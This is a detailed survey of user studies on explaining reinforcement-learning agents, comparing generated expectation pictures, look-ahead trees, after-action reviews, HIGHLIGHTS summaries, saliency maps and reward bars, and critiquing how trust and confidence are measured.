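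The experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, to which the researchers added a kitchen. Agents had to make coffee from ingredients scattered nearby. The recipes deliberately included strange ingredients, such as lava or milk straight from a cow, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed the world in one way and recorded the agent failing.

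All 70 participants saw the video of each failure and four snapshots from it, one taken when the agent left the best route and three at random moments. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture of what the agent had been expecting. Everyone then named the cause by combining one of four objects with one of four verb phrases.

| What the researchers did | Right with pictures | Right without |
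|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |
| Guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The overall result has a p-value below 0.00001, but the test treats all 280 answers as independent, although each person gave four. This makes little difference, because even if each person's four answers carried no more information than one, the 38-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 60 points. The tests for single scenarios avoid the problem because they use one answer per person, and the largest of their four p-values is 0.006.

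The pictures clearly helped people answer the question, but the question was very well suited to pictures. The researchers had changed one thing in a kitchen that the agent had memorized, and the pictures showed roughly how that kitchen had looked before. Participants who saw them could compare the two versions to find the change, while the other group had to work out what was missing or out of place without any picture of the original.

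A plain photograph of the untouched kitchen might have worked just as well without requiring a world model, but no group saw one. The study didn't compare the generated pictures with any other type of explanation, so it can't show whether they are better than a saliency map, a clip of the agent succeeding during training, or one of the text explanations from earlier experiments.

The experiment also did not test what-if rollouts. The forward model predicted where the wanted action would have led, but this prediction was not shown to participants, and neither were the simulated moves in *RACCER*. Participants saw still images of a world in which the agent would supposedly have taken the wanted action, but they never saw it do so. The task is more like the Space Invaders experiment, where people also compared pairs of pictures, although the clue there was the one object that never changed rather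 than the one that did.

The scenario with the unneeded object is the best test of whether people understood the agent. Anyone who knows the recipe has good reason to ignore an object that isn't in it. But the agent had learned to work in one particular kitchen, and it failed when that object was removed. Only 1 of 33 people worked this out without the pictures, which is no better than guessing, compared with 10 of 37 who had them. That is a real improvement, but almost three quarters of the people whose pictures showed the missing object still gave another answer. Some may have noticed that it was gone and decided that it couldn't matter.

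Singh and colleagues deliberately trained fragile agents, each in a kitchen that never varied, because they needed failures with a single known cause and a sturdier agent might have coped with the change. In practice, an agent can also fail because of several slightly unusual conditions at once, or because its policy is poor even in familiar surroundings. A picture of the expected world would then look much like the real one, and the user would have no clear difference to find. The researchers warn that the world models have to make good predictions about states the agent seldom visits, but world models in such agents tend to lose accuracy about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy.

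People who saw the pictures were more satisfied with the explanations and reported less mental effort and more trust. They took about as long as the others, 3.6 minutes per scenario compared with 3.7. Showing people what the agent expected was meant to help them change its surroundings to get the behaviour they want. The experiment didn't test whether they could do this, because participants named what was wrong with the kitchen but weren't asked to fix it and see whether the agent made the coffee.

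## Studies of people inspecting an agent's look-ahead tree

Some agents simulate several possible futures before each move. The futures an agent rejected are part of the calculation behind its decision, so nobody has to construct a what-if rollout. A person who can read that calculation can check it step by step, and may find mistakes that never show in the agent's play.

The agent chooses an action by building a look-ahead tree. It lists the actions it could take from the present state, and a world model predicts the state that would follow each one. The agent then repeats this from each predicted state. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after a few steps and estimates how good each end point is. It then works back to the start and picks the action that leads to the best result.

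### How one wrong prediction changes a decision

Suppose the agent in the muddy gridworld looks two moves ahead. The table shows its predicted position after each move, the points for that move, and the points it is predicted to earn from there on.

| Branch | After move 1 | After move 2 | Value of end point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | top row, column 1 (−1) | top row, column 2 (−1) | 7 | 5 |
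| Right, correct model | mud (−6) | clear square (−1) | 9 | 2 |
| Right, faulty model | dry ground (−1) | clear square (−1) | 9 | 7 |

With the correct model, the agent goes up. The faulty model wrongly predicts that the mud will be dry, so going right seems worth 7 points. The agent walks into the mud and earns 2 points instead of 5. Everything after the first step in that branch is correct, including the value of the end point.

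Someone who only watched this agent would probably conclude that it doesn't mind mud. The tree shows that the agent predicted dry ground, and anyone who knows that mud never dries in this world can spot the mistake without understanding the neural network. A rollout from the simulator would not explain the agent's choice, because it would show the mud where it really is. Equations that describe the game, like those of Madumal and colleagues, would not explain the choice either.

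### Experts search a tree with thousands of branches

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a game the team built with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings, which produce troops that march at the enemy without further orders. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

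The agent looks two rounds ahead. In the first round it considers 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy replies to each, and in the second round 5 actions and 3 replies to each, for a total of 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 end points. Because the enemy also chooses, the agent uses the minimax rule. It judges each action by the enemy reply that would hurt it most, then takes the action with the best result under that test.

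The interface showed a replay of the game and, for any round, a chart of the agent's estimated chance of winning with each of the 20 actions. Users could then open the tree, which at first displayed only the line of play the agent rated best for both sides. They could open other branches and move similar ones next to each other. Each predicted state appeared as a small map with the health of the bases and the number of troops in each area, which was possible because the agent plans with these quantities. Lam and colleagues warn that predicted states would be much harder to display for an agent that plans with a learned code whose numbers have no set meaning.

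Three developers of the software and two designers of the agent searched the trees together for about four hours. They looked at 13 games that the agent had lost, assuming that mistakes had contributed to the losses. Early rounds were unhelpful because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The group had more success with rounds just before a sudden drop in that estimate, and with rounds where the estimate varied a lot between actions.

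Most of the flaws they found broke a rule of the game or simple common sense:

- A damaged base regained health, although damage is permanent.
- Two branches had different numbers of marines in the bottom lane, although both players had acted only in the top lane.
- The enemy had two immortals, a type of heavy unit, but no building that could produce them.
- The agent's base had almost no health left, yet the tree continued for another round and gave the agent a chance of winning.
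- Two nearly identical branches ended with the agent expecting to win in different lanes.

The first three are errors in predicted states. The last is an error in the value of an end point. The fourth might be the same kind of error as the last, or a failure to stop the search when the game was over.

The flaw was simple enough to check for with a script, so the team searched every tree from six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of the games, the agent made this mistake shortly before it lost. The mistake may not have caused the losses, though. Lam and colleagues think the model predicted weak bases poorly because the agent rarely had one late in its training. An agent that is about to lose usually has a weak base, so the mistake would be more likely then even if it did no harm. The team also didn't run the script on any games that the agent won. A better test would be to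 correct the predicted health and see whether the agent chooses differently, as it would in the muddy gridworld.

A case study like this can show whether people find unplanted faults when they have to decide where to look. The scored Space Invaders and coffee experiments couldn't show this, because the researchers created the fault themselves and chose which frames people saw. The Tug of War team did find such faults, but the share they found is unknown because there is no list of all the agent's flaws. The study also had no comparison group, and the team had built the agent, so their results are a poor guide to how well its users would do.

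### What people look for without a tree

Ordinary viewers may look in different places from the experts. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, asked 20 students to watch a 16-minute StarCraft II match and work out how an AI was playing. None studied computer science, and all had played the game. They worked in pairs and talked as they watched, so the researchers could record what the students wanted to know. The pairs could pause, rewind, move around the map and inspect any unit.

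The supposed AI was a human professional. The researchers hid the players' names, labelled one as a computer and said it still had some flaws. They did this because they couldn't find a real agent that played well enough and had suitable replays.

The pairs asked each other 202 questions, and 148 (73%) were about what was happening or had happened. Only 21 were about why the player did or didn't do something, and 16 were about what could happen. About half of the "why" and "why not" questions came up when people saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. A system that offers a what-if rollout for every decision would therefore often answer a question the viewer doesn't have. These numbers are a rough guide at best, since two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, and people may not have asked questions their partner was unlikely to be able to answer.

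People also missed events that they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed building a new base as a key decision, but seven of those eight overlooked at least one of the eight new bases in the match. Penney and colleagues traced nine of these oversights to distractions, eight of which were troops fighting or seeming about to fight. Viewers also stopped noting scouting missions once the fighting began, although the missions continued. A tree could distract viewers in the same way. Someone focused on the predicted destruction of a base may not notice that the next picture shows the wrong number of marines.

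The study is good evidence of what people attend to when they think they are watching an AI, but it can't show whether they would understand a real one. A professional's decisions usually make sense to other players, and there was no policy or tree to check the pairs' conclusions against.

### A review procedure borrowed from the army

The Oregon State University research group behind the Tug of War agent also worked on how people should search a tree. According to an article from the university, reviewers could at first explore the agent however they liked, and their success varied widely. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, concluded that people need a structured process.

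The group adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) describe the first version in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the person then does the following:

1. They say what should happen next.
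2. They watch the game and describe what happened.
3. They say why it happened, note anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and study the agent's tree.
4. They say what they would change, and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.

At the end, they sum up what they learned from all the decisions.

Eleven students with no training in AI inspected an agent's look-ahead tree printed on paper. Many said the questions they were asked kept their thinking organized. One saw no need for help because of previous experience with strategy games, and some found the questions repetitive. Mai and colleagues judged that every participant reached the level of "evaluating" on a scale teachers use to classify learning. Participants at this level give reasons for their judgements of the agent, but those judgements may be wrong.

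Some students' interpretations of the agent's behaviour were clearly wrong. One student felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another described a plan that the agent had supposedly followed since the start of the game. The tree could not have contained such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. People who see two correct steps of an agent's reasoning may invent the rest, which would make their forecasts poor.

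### Separating the procedure from the tree

The first study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students benefited from the questions or from the tree. Two later studies each varied one of these and kept the other the same.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports the first study again and adds a second, in which all 22 students followed the review procedure. Half could explore the full tree. The others saw a tree cut off after the agent's own next actions, which gave each action an estimated chance of winning but showed no predicted states. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions.

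The group with the full tree wrote 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the other group wrote 20. In a 2021 overview of the project, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues add that 10 of the 11 people with the full tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 others. If the full tree made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

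The content of the statements is more informative than their number, because people who see more predictions have more to write about. People with the short tree complained about strategy, for instance that the agent hadn't spent all its money. Some of those with the full tree also found wrong predictions. One noticed that only two immortals had appeared and that the agent had predicted the marines incorrectly. But nobody scored the statements for accuracy, and the 13 "bug reports" (9 with the full tree, 4 with the short one) could include remarks that the explanation was confusing. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, 10 never opened another branch of the tree.

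Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, showed all 65 participants the same trees but had only 33 follow the full review procedure. All the participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. They looked for problems in the agent's reasoning at two points in a game that it lost. The trees contained ten known bugs, five in the predicted states and five in the predicted outcomes.

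Both groups predicted the agent's next action and described what it did. The review group also had to explain why the agent had acted that way and what they would change, and answer similar questions about each problem they reported. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the tree before moving to another. The other group could look at any part of the tree in any order. For each bug, participants earned half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the problem correctly.

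| Average per person | With review (33 people) | Without review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that were right) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group did significantly better on all three measures. The gap in recall has a 95% range of about 9 to 22 percentage points, or roughly one to two extra bugs out of ten. For each of the ten bugs, more people found it in the review group than in the other group. The review group's precision was also higher (p = 0.046), so they probably weren't just reporting everything that looked odd.

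Judging by recall, people in the review group found about three times as many of the bugs as the comparison group did. Khanna and colleagues write that the review group was almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but this overstates the benefit because the figure is an odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of the probabilities.

This is the best evidence that the procedure helps, but it doesn't show which part helps. The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so they may have done better partly because the extra questions kept them looking for longer. Labels may also have helped. People whose labels referred to the game, to AI or to counting errors tended to score higher, but careful people may both write better labels and find more bugs.

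Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and the researchers had made the search easier. They cut the tree down to 5 of the agent's 20 actions and kept the parts that contained bugs. The bugs had all occurred naturally, but people in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. For example, one prediction gave the agent 21 marines in a lane where it should have had four at most. In an unmodified tree with thousands of branches, ordinary users would probably find a much smaller share in the same time.

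Neither experiment shows whether people who have studied an agent's tree can predict its behaviour. Khanna and colleagues could have tested this, because all their participants predicted the agent's purchases before seeing them. They asked for these predictions to make participants think about the agent's reasoning, and they report how many bugs participants found but not how often their predictions were right.

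## Saliency maps and strategy summaries under the same kinds of test

Researchers have tested strategy summaries and saliency maps with tasks much like those used for what-if rollouts. A strategy summary needs only recordings of the agent's play and its Q-values, and a saliency map needs only the agent's network and the current picture. A what-if rollout needs a simulator to play out actions the agent didn't take, so it is worth the extra work only if people learn more from it.

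### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, defined the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in state s. In the muddy gridworld, the agent passes through five squares before it reaches the goal. If moves into a wall don't count, the gaps are:

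| Square on the agent's route | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | up 5, right 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Top row, column 1 | right 6, down 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Top row, column 2 | right 7, left 5, down 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Top row, column 3 | right 8, down 8, left 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Top row, column 4 | down 9, left 7 | 2 | 2 |

HIGHLIGHTS would pick the second square of the top row, directly above the mud, where the agent would lose 5 points by stepping down. The viewer would see the agent walk past the mud but not what would happen if it stepped in.

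To make a summary, HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent for 50 games and keeps the five most important states, each in a clip of 40 states. Each time a more important state occurs, it replaces the least important one in the summary. The five clips may all show nearly the same situation, such as a narrow escape from a ghost, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which tests written summaries of an agent's policy.

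The method relies on the agent's own Q-values. If the agent is poorly trained, those values may not reflect how dangerous a situation is, so the summary could leave out the moments a viewer most needs to see.

### Choosing a player from its summary

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

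In the first experiment, 40 people saw every pair of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a right choice (right answers per wrong answer) were 12.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but its test statistic gives about 0.008. The difference between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips is significant with either value.

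In the second experiment, with 48 new people, the odds of choosing correctly were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. If people had chosen correctly half the time with random clips, they would have done so about 75% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 84% with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

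The opening clips were especially misleading for the easiest pair, the weakest and strongest agents. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and some viewers concluded that it would soon die. As in the four-room experiment by Frost and colleagues, accurate footage of an agent gave people a false belief about it.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the two weakest agents often pointed out that a ghost had caught one of the agents. That led them to the right answer, but better agents get caught too, and a five-clip summary doesn't show how often. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't overweight a single event.

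### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether people learn more from well-chosen clips, saliency maps, or both. They trained three agents to play Atari Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

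This version of the game has nine actions, and some of them do almost the same thing. The agents largely ignored some actions, so the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore measured importance by the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions. In the muddy gridworld, this rule would pick the starting square, where the agent decides to take the detour.

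To make the saliency maps, a program divides the Q-value of the chosen action among the neurons that contributed to it, then works back through the network, dividing each neuron's share the same way, until every pixel has a share. In most of the image-processing layers, it passes a neuron's whole share to the input that contributed most, which keeps the highlighted area small. The maps appeared as green patches on the video.

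The researchers also checked the maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. The maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the last layers, which compute the value of each action from what the network has detected. A map would therefore look much the same whichever action it was meant to explain, so it is a poor guide to why the agent chose one action over another.

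The researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Participants watched five clips of each agent, described its strategy, and chose up to three objects from a list of six as the most important to it. They gained points for right objects and lost points for wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents. The researchers excluded 5 people from the first task and 11 from the second for not watching enough of the videos.

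| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |
| Guessing | | | 50% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved the object scores, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without maps (p = 0.014).

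Saliency maps made no significant difference to either score. The most promising result was for choosing agents from random clips (p = 0.062). In the same groups, though, the maps seem to have made people worse at naming objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

Written descriptions of the agent's strategy scored slightly higher when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips came with saliency maps (2.13 points compared with 1.50, p = 0.088), mainly because more people wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. The green patches on the maps showed this, so the extra points may reflect how well people read the maps more than how well they understood the strategy.

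Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Some found the green patches hard to see in a moving video, and others didn't know how to interpret them. In pilot tests, some people thought widely spread highlights showed that an agent was thorough, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important. People who had studied or researched AI may have benefited more from the maps. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent 83% of the time with maps and 53% without them, and those who saw random clips with maps chose it 75% of the time. Each of these groups had only four or five people.

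### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of moving highlights by using still images. In a simple strategy game built for the study, the agent makes 14 decisions, each time attacking an object in one of four quarters of the map. The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward-decomposition bars, and one saw both.

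At each decision, participants predicted the target before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

The saliency maps showed which objects affected each reward bar. To make them, a program changed one property of an object at a time, for instance turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much the expected reward changed.

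Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations, but the data don't show that the two work better together than their separate effects would suggest, because two modest benefits added together would produce the same pattern.

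The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for hurting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes hit friendly units while trying random actions, and its Q-values still included the penalties for these accidents after it had stopped making them. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. A what-if rollout would probably not have revealed the fault, because the predicted harm never happened.

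There is weaker evidence that maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the fifteen people who noticed this had seen maps, but a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

No explanation was best overall for predicting the agent's actions, and no group improved as the game went on. Some decisions were so easy to predict that at least 75% of people without an explanation got them right. When the agent did something counterintuitive, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one case, the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friendly unit, and 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Of those who predicted correctly, 68% had seen reward bars.

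At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. Anderson and colleagues think that two explanations were too much to take in. The pattern alone is weak evidence for this, since four equally good groups would produce it at three or more decisions about one time in ten. But people with both explanations also accounted for 17 of the 27 cases where someone ran out of time. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, adds that people who saw bars found their explanations more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps did (p = 0.007).

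### Replacing the maps with reward bars

Septon and colleagues suspected that Huber's participants had gained little from saliency maps because the maps don't show how the highlighted objects affect a decision. They repeated the design with reward-decomposition bars in place of the maps. After exclusions, 127 people judged the highway agents' preferences and 159 judged those of three Pac-Man agents. Half the groups saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw random ones. Groups with bars saw still images instead of the videos shown to the other groups, because the bars take time to read.

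The bars improved scores in both games, whether the researchers chose the situations with HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Among people who saw only videos, those shown HIGHLIGHTS clips did significantly better than those shown random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not in the highway game. Among people who had the bars, choosing the situations with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For the highway agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars compared the two rewards correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS situations and 44% with random ones. For a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills, the corresponding scores were 31% and 20%. Guessing would give 33%, so the Pac-Man score with HIGHLIGHTS is hardly evidence that people understood the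 preference.

### Where saliency maps have helped

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from a fault-finding test in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017). The maps score each patch of the screen by how much blurring it changes the network's output:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original picture, I′ is the picture with the blurred patch, and π is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities.

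The researchers created a faulty agent by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The pixels encoded the action that an expert agent would most likely take. The faulty agent learned to rely on them, while a control agent trained with random hints, so it had to learn from the game itself. Even the researchers couldn't tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

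Thirty-one students watched both agents, then watched the same videos with saliency maps. The share who correctly judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% (11 people) to 58.1% (18 people). With the maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels as the faulty agent's main source of information.

Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and the published totals aren't enough to calculate one. The p-value would be 0.016 if seven people switched to the right answer and nobody switched away from it, but 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have contributed to the improvement.

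Still, what-if rollouts could easily miss this kind of fault. If a program forced the faulty agent to make one wrong move, the hint pixels would still show what an expert would do next, and the agent would recover like a competent player. A rollout would expose the fault only if someone already suspected the pixels and changed them, whereas the maps drew attention to the pixels without any prior suspicion.

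For prediction, the results are less encouraging. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man. Their program erases an object from the picture and recalculates the Q-value of the agent's action:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

The score is positive if the object makes the action more attractive and negative if it makes the action less attractive, a distinction that ordinary saliency maps don't make. But the map can miss the reason for a choice. In the muddy gridworld, erasing the mud would raise the value of going right from 2 to 7, so the mud scores −5 for that action. The value of going up is 5 with or without the mud, so the mud scores 0 for going up. The agent goes up, so a map for its chosen action would omit the only reason for the detour. A viewer would need a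 map for the foil, going right, to find that reason. Blurring the mud and measuring the change in the policy would avoid this problem, because the agent would switch from going up to going right.

Forty people first judged whether a set of object maps matched a video they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. They then watched new clips that stopped just before an important move. Half saw three object maps from the end of the clip, and the other half saw three ordinary screenshots. The map group predicted 58.0% of moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points (95% range about −6 to +9).

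The maps did significantly better than the screenshots in two of the ten situations and significantly worse in one. In one of the situations where the maps did better, Pac-Man could go left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, but 60% of those who saw maps correctly predicted that it would go down. This suggests that maps can correct people's assumptions about an agent's goals. The test put the maps at a slight disadvantage, though, because they replaced the screenshots and showed neither the walls nor what each object was. People who could see both might have done better.

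Better maps might also help. *Explain Your Move* (2019) describes a method that produces more focused maps, and reports that people in a chess study found them easier to interpret than older kinds. The study compared only saliency methods, so it doesn't show that maps are better than other explanations.

### From a highlighted region to a cause

Even when a saliency map correctly shows which parts of the picture affect an agent's output, people still have to infer the agent's strategy from it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) argues that researchers often use saliency maps to make claims about strategy that no observation could disprove. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

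Greydanus and colleagues give a good example of such a hypothesis. Their agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. From ordinary footage, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The maps showed that it was attending to little except its own paddle, not even the ball, so they concluded that it had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the opponent is completely predictable. This is plausible, but the agent also had a memory and might have been tracking the ball from earlier frames. Someone could test this by changing the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour and seeing whether the agent still wins the point.

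That test would produce a what-if rollout from an altered state. A saliency map can therefore suggest what to change, and a rollout can show whether the change matters. In the user studies of saliency maps, participants inferred a strategy from a few maps but couldn't alter the game to check it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers also typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and judge its strategy by eye.

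### Which comparisons include rollouts

Four comparisons put some form of what-if rollout and a competing explanation in the same experiment:

| Rollout | Competing explanation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if clips (Frost and colleagues) | Critical-state clips, a kind of strategy summary | Predict the agent's behaviour | Rollouts better on one task, no significant difference on the other |
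| Clips of two agents parting ways (Amitai and Amir) | Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries | Choose the better Frogger player | Rollouts better for all three pairs |
| COViz | Clips of the agent's own driving | Compare the agent's rewards | No significant difference reported |
| COViz | Reward decomposition | Compare the agent's rewards | No significant difference |

None of these experiments included saliency maps. The nearest comparison is the Ms. Pac-Man goal test by Towers and colleagues, in which people did far better with retrieved clips than with saliency maps. However, the clips had no foil.

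Comparing what-if rollouts with saliency maps therefore means comparing results from different experiments, which can be misleading. What-if clips beat ordinary footage by 32 points in Frost's continuation task, while object maps beat screenshots by only 1.5 points in Ms. Pac-Man. But people who saw the ordinary footage in Frost's task did far worse than guessing, which left much more room for improvement.

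A similar problem arises with explanations shown alongside reward bars. In the highway task, people scored much higher with COViz and bars than with bars alone, whereas using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the situations shown with the bars brought no significant improvement overall. Seeing the car move, rather than the foil, could account for this difference, because COViz added a video to the bars, while Septon and colleagues changed only which still images people saw.

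## Effects on trust and confidence

Several of the experiments described so far also asked people how much they trusted the agent or how sure they were of their answers. Researchers usually count a rise in trust as a success. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that researchers usually don't know whether that trust is warranted. If a model is poor, a good explanation should make people trust the model less.

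A study that reports only average trust can make the less useful explanation look better. Suppose one agent succeeds nine times out of ten and another three times out of ten, and people who have seen no explanation rate their trust in both at 3 out of 5. An explanation that moves both ratings to 4 raises average trust, but people still can't tell the agents apart. A different explanation might move the better agent's rating to 4 and the worse agent's to 2, which leaves the average at 3 but lets people know which agent to rely on.

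Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that people who trust a robot too little interfere unnecessarily, while those who trust it too much expect it to handle situations it can't, and someone may get hurt.

### What a trust question asks about

If a what-if video clearly shows that an agent gets stuck whenever it starts on the left side of the board, a viewer should have little trust in the agent there, a good deal of trust in the video, and high confidence when predicting what the agent will do. An average of these three ratings would therefore mean very little.

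Questionnaires often blur these differences. In a common one, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), people rate things such as their confidence in "the tool", how predictable its outputs are and how wary they are of it. In a study of explanations, "the tool" could mean the agent or the display that explains it. The agent that always gets stuck would deserve a high score for predictability. Another item, which *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) prints in full, includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which a well-informed person should disagree with for almost any agent.

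Some researchers ask participants about the explanation directly. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses statements such as "This explanation is misleading". This makes it clear that participants are judging the explanation, not the agent, but it doesn't measure whether they would rely on the agent.

People's reported trust may also differ from their behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and suggests that confusing the two may be one reason for conflicting findings on whether transparency increases trust. Most of the experiments with reinforcement-learning agents measured only trust.

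### Confidence and accuracy in the goal experiments

The best data on confidence come from the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which 100 people guessed agents' goals. After each guess, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The table counts the top two levels as confident. Each explanation received 400 answers.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Right when confident | Right otherwise | Confident but wrong |
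|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved clip | 271 | 56.8% | 45.7% | 117 |
| Expected-reward timeline | 180 | 36.7% | 33.6% | 114 |
| Next action | 220 | 27.7% | 30.0% | 159 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 23.9% | 21.7% | 143 |

With saliency maps, participants were confident in 188 answers but got only 45 of them right, slightly fewer than the 47 expected from guessing.

With clips, participants got 154 of 271 confident answers right. This may not be overconfidence, because the scale doesn't attach a percentage to "confident" and some people may use it for anything better than even odds. But participants were still wrong in 23 of the 58 cases where they were "very confident", which is too often on any ordinary reading of those words.

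When participants saw clips, their confidence was at least some guide to their accuracy. Confident answers were right 11 percentage points more often than the rest (95% range about 1 to 22, if all the answers are independent). With saliency maps, the difference was 2 points (about −6 to +10). The gap between these two differences is 9 points, but its range is about −4 to +22, so confidence may not be a better guide with clips than with saliency maps.

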